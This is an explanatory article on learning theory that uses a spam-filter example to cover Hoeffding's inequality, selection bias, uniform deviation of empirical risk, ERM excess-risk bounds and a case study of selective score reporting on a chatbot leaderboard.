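# Uniform deviation of empirical risk over a hypothesis class, and its use in bounding the error of a predictor chosen from data

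## Risk, empirical risk and the guarantee for one fixed predictor

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule that fits a set of examples will also work on new ones. Much of it concerns the fact that a rule chosen because it made few mistakes on some data usually has a higher error rate on other data, and the original data do not show how much higher. The uniform deviation is one of the theory's main tools for bounding this increase. Each predictor that could have been chosen has a gap, the amount by which its average error on the data falls below its true error rate. The uniform deviation is the largest of these gaps. If it is small, the chosen predictor's gap is small too, whatever the method of choosing.

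Glivenko and Cantelli proved the first uniform convergence result in the 1930s, and Vapnik later worked out its relation to learning (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, *Understanding Machine Learning*, 2014). All such results build on a simpler guarantee for a single predictor chosen independently of the data.

### The setting

We use a spam filter as the illustration throughout, as the textbook *Foundations of Machine Learning* does to introduce its vocabulary. An example, written z, is an email together with its correct label, spam or genuine. The theory assumes that examples come from a probability distribution D, called the data distribution, which here describes the mail that reaches a certain mailbox. D is unknown, but we have a sample of n labelled emails z₁, …, zₙ, each drawn independently from D.

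A predictor h is a function that takes an email and returns a label. The loss ℓ(h, z) is a number from 0 to 1 that scores the predictor's mistake on one example z. In classification, the loss is usually 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right, but other values in this range are allowed. For example, an office that is especially concerned about losing real mail might set the loss to 1 for deleting a genuine message and 0.2 for letting spam through.

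Two averages of this loss carry the whole subject. The risk is the expected loss on a new example,

L(h) = E[ℓ(h, z)], with z drawn from D,

and the empirical risk is the average loss on the sample,

L̂(h) = (1/n) · (ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, zₙ)).

With the right-or-wrong loss, L(h) is the probability that the filter mislabels the next email, and L̂(h) is the fraction of the n sample emails that it mislabels. We can compute L̂(h) from the sample but not L(h), because D is unknown. The difference L(h) − L̂(h) is the generalisation gap, the amount by which the empirical risk underestimates the risk.

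A spam filter is normally chosen from many candidates. The set of candidates is the hypothesis class H, which must be fixed before anyone sees the sample. For example, H might contain every rule that gives a weight to each of 5,000 words, adds up the weights of the words in an email and flags the email if the total passes a threshold. A selection rule is any procedure that takes the sample and returns a member of H, written ĥ. The most common selection rule is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which returns a predictor with the lowest empirical risk, breaking ties in any way.

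The predictor in H with the lowest true risk is h*. (An infinite class may have no exact best member, in which case h* can be one close to the best.) The excess risk L(ĥ) − L(h*) is how much higher the true risk of ĥ is than that of h*. Both predictors are unknown before the sample arrives. ĥ depends on which emails are in the sample, whereas h* depends only on D and H, so it would be the same for any sample.

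Notation varies in the literature. The table of textbook notation in Sutherland's course notes *Statistical Learning Theory* (2025) lists R as well as L for the risk, and m as well as n for the number of examples.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose that the mail software comes with a built-in filter h, whose makers never had access to this mailbox. The mailbox's owner labels n emails by hand and counts the filter's mistakes. How far below the true risk can the measured risk fall?

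The expected value of L̂(h) is exactly L(h), since each of the n losses has expected value L(h) and averaging preserves that. The law of large numbers adds that L̂(h) converges to L(h) as n grows. Neither fact helps much with a particular sample. As Sutherland (2025) points out in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, a limit gives no guarantee at n = 1,000, only that things work eventually. A bound that holds at every n comes from Hoeffding (1963), whose paper *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* limits the chance that a sum of independent terms strays far from its mean, given only the range of each term. For losses in [0,1] and any ε > 0 it gives

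P( L(h) − L̂(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The probability here is over the draw of the sample. The filter does not vary and neither does its risk.

Such an average concentrates because independent errors mostly cancel. For the average to be badly off, a large surplus of the emails must err in the same direction, which is unlikely when the emails are independent. Hsu's slides *Generalization theory* illustrate this with a random walk of n steps, each forward or backward on the toss of a fair coin. After 10,000 steps the walker could in principle be 10,000 steps from the start, but the expected distance is at most √n, which is 100. Dividing the sum by n gives an average whose typical error is of order 1/√n. Boundedness matters because it stops any one term from outweighing the cancellation among the others.

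The argument so far covers the typical error. The exponential in Hoeffding's bound limits the probability of rare errors, and deriving it takes a short further argument. Let dᵢ = L(h) − ℓ(h, zᵢ) be the shortfall on email i. Each dᵢ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, and the bad event is that the dᵢ add up to nε or more.

1. For any λ > 0, the bad event is the same as the event that exp(λ(d₁ + … + dₙ)) is at least exp(λnε). Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity exceeds t with probability at most its mean divided by t) bounds the probability by the mean of the first exponential divided by the second.
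2. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Because the emails are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means.
3. Each of these means is at most exp(λ²/8), which holds for any variable with mean zero and range 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε).
4. The value λ = 4ε makes this as small as possible, and the result is exp(−2nε²).

Independence enters at the second step and nowhere else. Without it the product does not split, and the proof stops there.

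Hoeffding's inequality gives a much tighter bound than cruder methods for Hsu's random walk. Applying Markov's inequality directly bounds the probability that the walker ends 4√n or more steps from the start by 1/4, while Hoeffding's bounds it by less than 1 in 1,000. According to Bentkus's *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (2004), the 1963 inequalities were first improved in 1995, when Talagrand supplied some missing factors.

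### From a probability to a margin

In practice people fix the tolerable chance of failure and ask for the margin that goes with it. Call that chance δ, set exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solve for ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 3.00. Dividing by 2n = 2,000 gives 0.0015, and the square root is about 0.039. If the built-in filter mislabels 60 of the 1,000 emails, its owner can conclude with 95% confidence that its risk is at most 0.060 + 0.039 = 0.099.

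The 95% applies to the procedure. Of all the samples of 1,000 emails that could have come from the mailbox, at most one in twenty would give a false bound, and the owner cannot tell whether this sample is one of them.

| Emails n | Margin at δ = 0.05 | Margin at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.077 | 0.118 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| 4,000 | 0.019 | 0.029 |
| 16,000 | 0.010 | 0.015 |

Halving the margin takes four times the data, because n sits under a square root. The margin depends much less on δ, which enters through a logarithm. Cutting the chance of failure by a factor of fifty, from 0.05 to 0.001, widens the margin only by about half. This weak dependence on δ will be important once the guarantee has to cover many predictors at the same time.

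The same inequality holds in the other direction, for samples that overstate the risk. To cover both directions at once, we split δ between them, which changes ln(1/δ) to ln(2/δ) and raises the margin at 1,000 emails from 0.039 to 0.043. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) solves the two-sided version for the number of test examples a developer needs. A margin of 0.1 at δ = 0.05 requires 185 examples, and a margin of 0.01 at δ = 0.01 requires 26,492.

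Hoeffding's margin is often wider than necessary. The inequality uses only the range of the losses, so it must allow for the worst case, a filter that is wrong half the time, whose measured risk fluctuates the most. For a filter with a risk near 0.06, the fluctuations are about half that size, and the margin of 0.039 is about five standard deviations.

When the loss only records whether a prediction is right or wrong, the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution, which gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, works through a case with 38 mistakes on 100 examples at δ = 0.1, two-sided. Hoeffding's bound puts the risk between 0.26 and 0.50, and the exact binomial calculation puts it between 0.30 and 0.47. The difference is greatest when the empirical risk is near zero. For a filter that makes no mistakes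 on 1,000 emails, Langford derives an upper bound on the risk of ln(1/δ)/n, which is 0.003 at δ = 0.05, while Hoeffding's bound is 0.039.

Langford also warns against the common shortcut of reporting the measured error plus or minus two estimated standard deviations. For the filter with no mistakes, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval has zero width, which would imply certainty from a finite sample. The square-root formula always gives an interval of positive width. Most of the theory starts from this formula, despite its slack, because it is simple, covers any loss in [0,1], and combines easily with other arguments.

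### What the guarantee assumes

The first assumption is that the loss is bounded. If it lies between a and b instead of 0 and 1, the margin grows by a factor of b − a. Suppose the office measures its losses in dollars, and one email in 100,000 is an invoice whose deletion costs $1 million. A filter that deletes these invoices loses an average of $10 per email from them alone, but about 99% of samples of 1,000 emails contain no such invoice, so their empirical risk doesn't include this loss. The inequality still holds, but with a range of $1 million the margin is about $39,000 per email, which is too large to be useful. Some common losses have no upper limit, such as the logistic loss, which grows without bound as a predictor becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

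The examples must also be independent draws from the distribution on which the filter will work. Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in his model and says that the strength of all his results depends on it. Spam easily violates it. Suppose the 1,000 emails are ten mass mailings of a hundred nearly identical copies each, and the filter gets all the copies of a mailing right or all of them wrong. The sample then contains only ten independent observations, so the correct margin is the one for n = 10, about 0.39. Spammers also change their methods, so last month's mail may come from a different distribution than next month's. Nagler (2024) points out in his lecture notes, *Statistical Learning Theory*, that the theory can relax the assumption to allow for dependence over time or for drift, but the analysis becomes more complicated.

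The last assumption is that the predictor does not depend on the examples used to score it. The built-in filter meets this assumption because its makers never saw this mailbox. The predictor h* also meets it, since h* is unknown but does not depend on the sample, and Sutherland applies Hoeffding's inequality to it directly. The predictor ĥ that a selection rule returns does not meet it. Every email in the sample helped to determine ĥ, so its losses on those emails are no longer independent, and step 2 of the proof fails. The formula can still be computed from a filter's error on its own training data. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses it this way for comparison, but includes the caveat that the guarantee does not automatically carry over and reports a separate check of how often the bound holds.

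### Why a fresh test set works

Most filters learn from data, and the standard way to recover the guarantee is to hold some of that data out of training. The owner randomly splits the labelled emails into a training set and a test set, runs any learning procedure on the training set, and fixes the resulting filter before scoring it on the test set.

If the training emails are held fixed, the trained filter is one particular function. The test emails are independent draws from D that had no influence on it, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with n equal to the size of the test set. The bound holds for every possible training set, so it also holds when the training set is random. The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) similarly applies the inequality to a fixed classifier's losses on the held-out points, which are independent bounded variables.

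The bound does not depend on how the filter was produced. A test set of 1,000 emails gives the same margin of 0.039 whether the filter has five weights or five billion, and whether it was trained carefully or carelessly. Langford describes this as a game between a learner and a verifier, in which the learner's only obligation is to commit to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples.

The guarantee for a fixed predictor no longer applies once test results influence which predictor is chosen. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, explains that when people score many models on one test set and keep the best, that model's test error understates its true error, sometimes substantially.

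Even if a test set is used only once, its emails cannot also train the filter. Langford notes that for some natural learning problems, the extra examples would have reduced the true error from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 0. A test set can also be used to evaluate a filter only after training. During training, the learning procedure has to compare candidates by their empirical risk on the training emails, and the guarantee for one fixed predictor gives no reason to expect that the candidate with the lowest empirical risk will have a low true risk.

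## How choosing a predictor from the data biases its measured error

Suppose the office trains its own spam filter. It tests every filter in a class H on 1,000 labelled emails and keeps ĥ, the one with the fewest mistakes, which mislabels 60. If the office had fixed a filter before seeing these emails and it had made 60 mistakes, its risk would be at most 0.099 with 95% confidence. The same calculation isn't valid for ĥ, whose risk could be much higher.

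### Why Hoeffding's inequality does not cover the chosen predictor

Hoeffding's inequality needs losses that are independent and that each have expected value L(h). The losses of ĥ on the sample are not independent (Kakade, *Empirical Process Theory and Oracle Inequalities*), because all 1,000 emails helped to determine ĥ.

The measured error of ĥ is also biased downward. The office kept ĥ because its losses on these particular emails were low, so its expected loss on an email from the sample is usually lower than on a new one. Dependence alone could make the measured error noisier without biasing it.

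The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) remark that the Hoeffding bound "almost does what we need, but not quite so". The bound holds with high probability for each fixed h in H, but this does not guarantee that it holds with high probability for ĥ, even though ĥ is a member of H, because ĥ is chosen from the data. The guarantee for ĥ would follow if, with high probability, the bound held for every h in H simultaneously.

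### For each predictor, or for all of them at once

Compare these two guarantees, with the same margin ε in both:

- **Separate:** for each h in H, with probability at least 1 − δ, L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + ε.
- **Simultaneous:** with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H, L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + ε.

Hoeffding's inequality proves only the separate guarantee. To see the difference, imagine a huge table with a row for every sample of 1,000 emails that could arrive and a column for every filter in H. Put a cross in a cell if that sample makes that filter look better than it is by more than ε. (Assume for simplicity that all the samples are equally likely.)

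Under the separate guarantee, each column has crosses in at most a fraction δ of the rows. Crosses in different columns can fall in different rows, so with enough columns every row may contain a cross. The simultaneous guarantee requires at least a fraction 1 − δ of the rows to contain no crosses.

If we fix a filter in advance, we choose a column before we know the row, and we land on a cross with probability at most δ. A selection rule chooses the column after the row is known. ERM chooses the filter with the lowest measured error in that row. Filters that look much better than they are tend to have low measured errors, so ERM is more likely to land on a cross than a filter fixed in advance.

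A guarantee that holds simultaneously for all predictors in H implies one that holds for each predictor separately, and the two are the same if H has only one member. A bound on the uniform deviation, the largest gap between empirical and true risk in H, is a simultaneous guarantee, so it applies to the predictor ĥ chosen from the data.

### A thousand filters that guess

The following example has no real pattern to find, so any apparent success comes from selection. Suppose a fair coin toss decides each email's label, regardless of its text. Before drawing the sample, we build 1,000 filters, using a separate fair coin toss to fix each filter's label for each possible email. Every filter performs at chance on new mail, so L(h) = 0.5 for all of them.

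We now score the filters on 1,000 emails. The number of mistakes a filter makes has a binomial distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation √(1000 × ¼) ≈ 15.8. The filters' scores are independent because the coins are. The lowest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the best filter makes about 500 − 3.24 × 15.8 ≈ 449 mistakes, a measured error of about 45%.

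The single-predictor margin at δ = 0.05 is 0.0387. It fails for a filter whose measured error is more than 0.0387 below 0.5, that is, 461 mistakes or fewer.

1. For one filter, the probability of 461 mistakes or fewer is about 0.0074. This is well within the 0.05 that Hoeffding's inequality allows.
2. The margin fails for the best filter if it fails for any filter, because all of them have the same true error and the best one has the lowest measured error.
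3. The probability that it fails for none of them is (1 − 0.0074)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0006.

So the margin fails for the best filter with probability about 99.9%. In the imagined table, only 0.74% of the cells in each column have crosses, but almost every row has at least one, and the average row has about seven.

| Filters compared | Average measured error of the best | Chance that the 0.039 margin fails for the best |
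|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 7% |
| 100 | 46.0% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 44.9% | 99.9% |

The bias in the measured error grows slowly with the number of filters, and going from 100 to 1,000 lowers the best score by only about one percentage point. But the margin was only 3.9 points, so even a modest bias makes it almost useless. If the office scored the winner on 1,000 fresh emails, its measured error would be about 50%, and the 3.9-point margin would be valid again.

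This example is close to a worst case for its size because the filters are independent. A thousand copies of the same filter would all make the same mistakes, so choosing among them would cause no bias. Real candidates usually fall between these extremes because they tend to make mistakes on the same emails.

### The optimism inequality

In the example every filter had the same risk. When the risks differ, ERM still produces a measured error that is too low on average. For any class with a best member h*,

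E[min L̂(h)] ≤ min L(h) ≤ E[L(ĥ)],

where both minimums are over H and the expectations are over the draw of the sample. The proof takes two steps.

1. On any sample, the lowest empirical risk in H is at most the empirical risk of h*, because h* is in H. So E[min L̂(h)] ≤ E[L̂(h*)]. The choice of h* doesn't depend on the sample, so its empirical risk is right on average: E[L̂(h*)] = L(h*) = min L(h).
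2. On any sample, ĥ is a member of H, so its risk is at least L(h*). Taking expectations gives L(h*) ≤ E[L(ĥ)].

The measured error of the ERM filter is therefore, on average, lower than the best risk that any filter in the class could achieve, while its true risk is higher. (Either inequality can be an equality, as when H has one member.)

Suppose the office tests two filters with true risks of 0.10 and 0.12 on 100 emails and chooses the one with the lower measured error. If their mistakes are independent, the normal approximation gives about a one-in-three chance of choosing the worse filter. The chosen filter's measured error averages about 0.091 and its true risk about 0.107, with the better filter's risk of 0.10 between the two averages.

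A filter fixed in advance has an average generalisation gap of zero. The winner's average gap is 0.016, and all of it comes from having used the same emails to choose the filter and to score it. This is the selection-dependent error. It has two parts, since for any sample

L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ) = [L(ĥ) − L(h*)] + [L(h*) − L̂(ĥ)].

The first bracket is the excess risk, about 0.007 in this example, which arises because the worse filter is sometimes chosen. The second, about 0.009, is the amount by which the winner's measured error falls below the best filter's true error. With the thousand guessing filters, the excess risk was zero because all the filters were equally good, so the whole five-point gap was in the second bracket.

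The inequality concerns averages, so on a particular sample the winner's measured error can still exceed its true error. It also gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The right-hand inequality holds for any selection rule, but the left-hand one depends on ERM choosing a predictor with the lowest empirical risk. If a rule instead kept the filter with the most mistakes on the sample, that filter's empirical risk would tend to be higher than its true risk.

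### A rule that memorises the sample

More emails would reduce the bias with the guessing filters, but for some classes no amount of data reduces it. Suppose each filter in H has a finite list of emails, and labels those emails spam and all others genuine. Suppose also that this mailbox receives only spam, and that each email includes an arrival time recorded so precisely that any particular email has probability zero.

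The selection rule puts every email in the sample on the list. The filter then makes no mistakes on the sample, so its empirical risk is 0. With probability 1, the next email is not on the list and the filter lets it through, so the filter's risk is 1. Both values would be the same with a sample of a million emails.

This is the largest gap possible for a loss in [0,1]. If a filter's list was fixed in advance, then with probability 1 none of its listed emails appears in the sample, so it mislabels every email there, just as it mislabels all new mail. Its gap is therefore zero, and the separate guarantee holds with a margin of zero. But for every sample, some filter in H has a gap of 1, so the uniform guarantee fails for any margin below 1.

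In a more ordinary mailbox, where 40% of mail is spam, a rule that labels only the sample's spam messages as spam would have an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of 0.4. The same problem can arise when no one designs the rule to memorise the sample. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* notes that if a model has more parameters than training examples, the parameter settings that fit the examples perfectly can include ones that memorise them and do badly on new data. Zero empirical risk doesn't distinguish these settings from one that captures the true pattern.

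### Publishing the best of several chatbots

Selection can also bias a published score without any training. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI chatbots by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each chatbot using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates skill from pairwise contests. Higher scores are better, so here selection biases the result upwards.

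Companies could privately test several variants of a model and publish only the best. The variants are the hypothesis class, the votes are the sample, and the company's choice is the selection rule. Most of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

To find out how common this was, they collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. They couldn't see these variants' scores, so the audit shows that companies had the opportunity but doesn't measure how much any of them gained from it.

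Their mathematical argument is a counterpart of the optimism inequality. If N variants have independent scores with the same distribution, the expected value of the highest exceeds the expected value of any one of them whenever N is at least 2 and the scores vary. To estimate the bias, they treated the variants as identical, so that their scores differ only because the number of votes is limited. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Multiplying by √(2 ln N) gives a bias of 17.7 points for 50 variants. This somewhat overestimates the bias, since the highest of 50 normal draws is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or about 14 points.

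They also tested this in March 2025 by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed much of this, objecting that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Noise averages out if a company publishes a score whatever its value, but always publishing the higher of two scores biases the result upward. A single pair of copies is too little data to estimate how large the bias is.

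LMArena's estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is fairly close to the 14 to 17.7 points above. For identical variants, then, the two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests.

The larger disagreement is about variants that differ in quality. Singh and colleagues simulated this case and reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes sampling noise with real differences in quality, and that finding the better model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

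The objection seems right about selection-dependent error. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as one of the study's calculations assumes, the study's formula puts the winner of 50 variants about 56 points above the average variant. Noise with a standard deviation of 6.3 points accounts for only 6.3²/(6.3² + 20²), or 9%, of the variance in the measured scores. If the true scores and the noise are both normal, as the study assumes, noise also accounts for 9% of the winner's expected lead, or about 5 points. The other 51 points are a real advantage, which fresh votes would confirm. Whether it is fair for some companies to test many more variants than others is a separate question.

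After the study, LMArena changed its rules. Under its policy of 27 May 2025, if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena marked the score as provisional until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes. The site is now called Arena, and its April 2026 policy still allows several private variants but treats any score gathered before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in.

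Like a fresh test set, fresh votes reduce the bias because they had no influence on which variant the company chose. They reduce it more slowly if the votes used for the selection stay in the score. With those 3,000 votes still included, adding 2,000 fresh ones removes only about two-fifths of the bias, reducing it from 11 points to about 7.

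## The uniform deviation and why it bounds the error of any selected predictor

Without fresh test data, bounding the risk of a chosen filter requires a single margin for the gap between empirical risk and true risk that holds for every filter in H. The uniform deviation is the smallest such margin for a given sample.

### One-sided and two-sided deviation

The one-sided uniform deviation is

U = sup [L(h) − L̂(h)], over all h in H.

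The supremum is the smallest number that no gap in the class exceeds. In a finite class, it is the largest gap. In an infinite class, the gaps may get arbitrarily close to a value that none of them reaches, and the supremum is then that value.

U = sup [L(h) − L̂(h)] is the most by which any filter's risk exceeds its empirical risk, and V = sup [L̂(h) − L(h)] is the most by which it falls below. The two-sided uniform deviation, sup |L(h) − L̂(h)|, is the larger of U and V. Authors use "uniform deviation" for both the one-sided and two-sided versions, so it helps to check which one a theorem bounds.

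The idea goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). They observed that many applications require estimating the probabilities of a whole class of events from one sample, and studied the maximum difference between frequency and probability over the class. In classification, each filter h defines the event that h mislabels an email. This event has probability L(h) and frequency L̂(h) in the sample.

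Suppose the office has three filters and scores them on 100 emails.

| Filter | Risk L | Empirical risk L̂ | L − L̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| h₂ | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| h₃ | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

h₃ has the largest gap, so U = 0.08. Empirical risk exceeds true risk for only one filter, h₁, so V = 0.03. The two-sided deviation is the larger of U and V, 0.08.

Another 100 emails would leave the true risks unchanged but give different empirical risks, and so different values of U and V. U is therefore random before the emails arrive. The office cannot compute U even afterwards, because it doesn't know the true risks. But we can show that U is small for most samples.

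*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) defines the two-sided uniform deviation in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The definition has to list everything the uniform deviation depends on: the sample size, the family of losses, the data distribution and the sample. The learning algorithm is not on the list, so a bound on the uniform deviation can apply to any algorithm.

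Wu (2021), in *Uniform bounds and empirical processes*, describes the two-sided deviation as a weak distance between the sample and the data distribution, as measured by the losses of the predictors in H. The two are close if every predictor in H has nearly the same average loss on both. Adding predictors to H never decreases this distance.

If H is uncountable, U may not be a measurable function of the sample, so probabilities involving U may be undefined. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes the standard ways to fix this. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, proves that a weaker measurability condition than the usual one is enough for a standard proof about classifiers.

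### The supremum argument

The argument that U controls the gap of a selected predictor has four steps.

1. Whatever the sample, the selection rule returns a member of H.
2. The gap of ĥ is therefore one of the gaps over which we take the supremum, so L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ) ≤ U.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, U ≤ ε.
4. So with probability at least 1 − δ, L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + ε.

Steps 1 and 2 involve no probability, so they hold for every sample, including very unrepresentative ones. The inequality in step 2 is trivial, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. It is useful because it replaces the gap of ĥ, which depends on the selection rule in a complicated way, with a quantity that does not depend on the rule.

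In the imagined table of samples and filters, U exceeds ε in exactly the rows that contain a cross. In every other row, the deviation is at most ε for whichever filter the rule chooses.

The argument doesn't require ĥ to have the lowest empirical risk. Seldin (2025) likewise notes in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* that the discussion of selection bias, and of the bound that corrects for it, applies to any selection rule that uses the sample. The rule could prefer simple filters, stop training early or break ties with a coin toss. An employee could also look through all the results and pick a favourite.

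Step 3 is the difficult one, and it is the step that uses independence and bounded losses. Step 1 can also fail, for example if someone looks at the emails and then invents a filter that was not in H.

With U = 0.08, the bounds on the risks of the three filters are 0.41, 0.37 and 0.35. The bound is exact for h₃ but too high by 0.11 for h₁ (true risk 0.30). A small U limits only how far the true risk can exceed the measured risk, so we also need a small V to conclude that the two are close. A small U or V does not make the risk itself low. With enough emails, U would be small for the thousand filters that guess, but each of them would still mislabel half of all new mail.

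### "The chosen predictor need not be the worst one"

U is the gap of the worst filter in the class, and the rule may choose a different one. If the office chose h₁, the gap would be −0.03, so a margin of 0.08 would be unnecessary.

The objection is right about that case, but no smaller margin would cover every selection rule. Fix H and the data distribution, and suppose U exceeds a margin ε with probability greater than δ. Whenever U exceeds ε, some filter in H has a gap larger than ε, by the definition of a supremum. A selection rule can return such a filter on those samples and any filter on the others. The gap of the filter it selects then exceeds ε with probability greater than δ, so the margin fails for this rule. A margin therefore holds for every selection rule, with probability at least 1 − δ for each, exactly when U stays within it with probability at least 1 − δ.

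Kakade uses the same construction, letting the selected parameter be the one that achieves the supremum.

A selection rule is any function from samples to filters, so this rule counts as one even though nobody could run it on purpose without knowing the true risks. If we assume only that a rule returns a member of H, we have no basis for excluding this one. The survey *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) makes this point about all algorithm-independent bounds, noting that they have to hold for the worst predictor in the class.

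Ordinary rules can also pick the worst filter without knowing the risks. ERM always picks it among the thousand guessing filters, because their risks are all equal, and also picks it in the table of three filters above.

The result concerns a single margin for all predictors. A bound can instead give each predictor its own margin, and *Generalization bounds for deep learning* calls such a bound non-uniform. Some of these margins can be smaller than U, but for the bound to cover every selection rule, each must be at least as large as its predictor's gap.

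If we know which rule the office uses, a small U is sufficient but not always necessary. For example, if the rule ignores the emails and always returns the built-in filter, Hoeffding's inequality applies however large U is. Kakade's notes say that, conceptually, anyone who selects a parameter from training data needs a uniform law of large numbers. That is correct for a guarantee that covers all rules, but a particular rule may not need one.

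A rule that does use the data can also have a much smaller gap than U. Seldin describes the task of predicting whether a student's birthday falls on an even or odd day, using a class that contains every mapping from student IDs to "even" or "odd". If there are 2,000 students and we draw 1,000 times at random with repetition, about 61% of the students will not appear in the sample. One possible rule memorises the birthdays in the sample and guesses the rest by tossing coins.

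- The rule makes no mistakes on the sample and is wrong about half of the unseen students, so its gap is about 0.30.
- The worst mapping in the class is also right about every student in the sample, but it is wrong about all the unseen ones. Its gap, which equals U, is about 0.61.

So U is about twice the gap of this rule. Shrinking the class can reduce the difference. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) considers pruning H to only the predictors that the algorithm returns on typical samples, which gives the tightest bound that uniform convergence can provide for that algorithm. In the birthday example, suppose we toss the coins once, before drawing the sample. The rule can then return only mappings that combine these guesses with some correct birthdays. These mappings are wrong only about students for whom the coin was wrong, roughly half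 of all students. The largest gap in the pruned class is therefore about 0.30, the same as the rule's gap.

Pruning does not always work this well, and researchers dispute whether it can explain the performance of neural networks. Other bounds use an additional assumption about the algorithm instead of a supremum, such as that its output changes little when one training example changes. Some rules learn successfully even though U stays large.

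### The excess risk of ERM

So far we have bounded the gap between the true and measured risk of ĥ. The office may also want to know how much worse ĥ is than h*, the best filter in the class. For ERM, a bound on U answers this question too. We add and subtract the two empirical risks:

L(ĥ) − L(h*) = [L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ)] + [L̂(ĥ) − L̂(h*)] + [L̂(h*) − L(h*)].

Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, calls the inequality that follows from this identity the starting point of any analysis of ERM. The terms need different arguments to bound them.

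1. **The gap of ĥ, L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ).** This is at most U. Suppose that U ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ/2.
2. **The difference in empirical risk, L̂(ĥ) − L̂(h*).** This is at most zero, because ERM returns a filter with the lowest empirical risk and h* is one of the candidates.
3. **The sampling error of h*, L̂(h*) − L(h*).** The choice of h* does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, this term is at most √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

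The probability that either of the two bounds fails is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(ĥ) − L(h*) ≤ ε + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For 1,000 emails and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.043. The number of filters in H affects only ε.

In the table, ERM returns h₃, and the best filter is h₁. The three terms are 0.08, −0.06 and 0.03, which add up to the true excess risk of 0.05. The bound replaces the −0.06 with zero, which gives 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11. (This uses the actual deviations, which the office would not know.) The bound is 0.06 too high because it ignores how much better h₃ did than h₁ on the sample, and it would be exact if the two filters had tied on the sample.

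The sampling error of h* drops out of a bound on the expected excess risk, because the empirical risk of a fixed filter equals its true risk on average. *Uniform Generalization, Concentration, and Adaptive Learning* (2016) uses this to show that the expected excess risk of ERM is at most its expected generalisation gap, which is at most the expected value of U.

Because the excess risk is never negative, the same source uses Markov's inequality to show that the chance of it being at least t is at most the expected gap divided by t. This bound is crude. For the office's two filters, with risks of 0.10 and 0.12 and an average gap of 0.016, it bounds the chance of an excess risk of 0.02 by 0.8, while the true chance is about one in three.

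### Why only one side has to hold for every predictor

The derivation uses a bound on L(h) − L̂(h) for every filter in H, but a bound on L̂(h) − L(h) only for h*. If a bad filter's empirical risk underestimates its true risk, ERM may choose that filter. An overestimate does no harm there, because it only makes ERM less likely to choose the filter. Overestimates matter only for the filters that ERM ought to choose, and a bound for h* is enough to cover that case.

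Many textbooks and papers use a shorter argument. Let Z be the two-sided uniform deviation. For any h in H,

L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + Z ≤ L̂(h) + Z ≤ L(h) + 2Z.

The excess risk is therefore at most twice the two-sided deviation. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, use this form for models that predict how large another model's loss will be on each input. The two-sided form doesn't require treating h* separately or splitting δ, and the inequality holds for every h at once. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) uses this to put the infimum of the risks on the right, even if no member of H attains it. Because of the factor of two, the paper needs a sample large enough to keep Z below ε/2 to guarantee an excess risk of at most ε.

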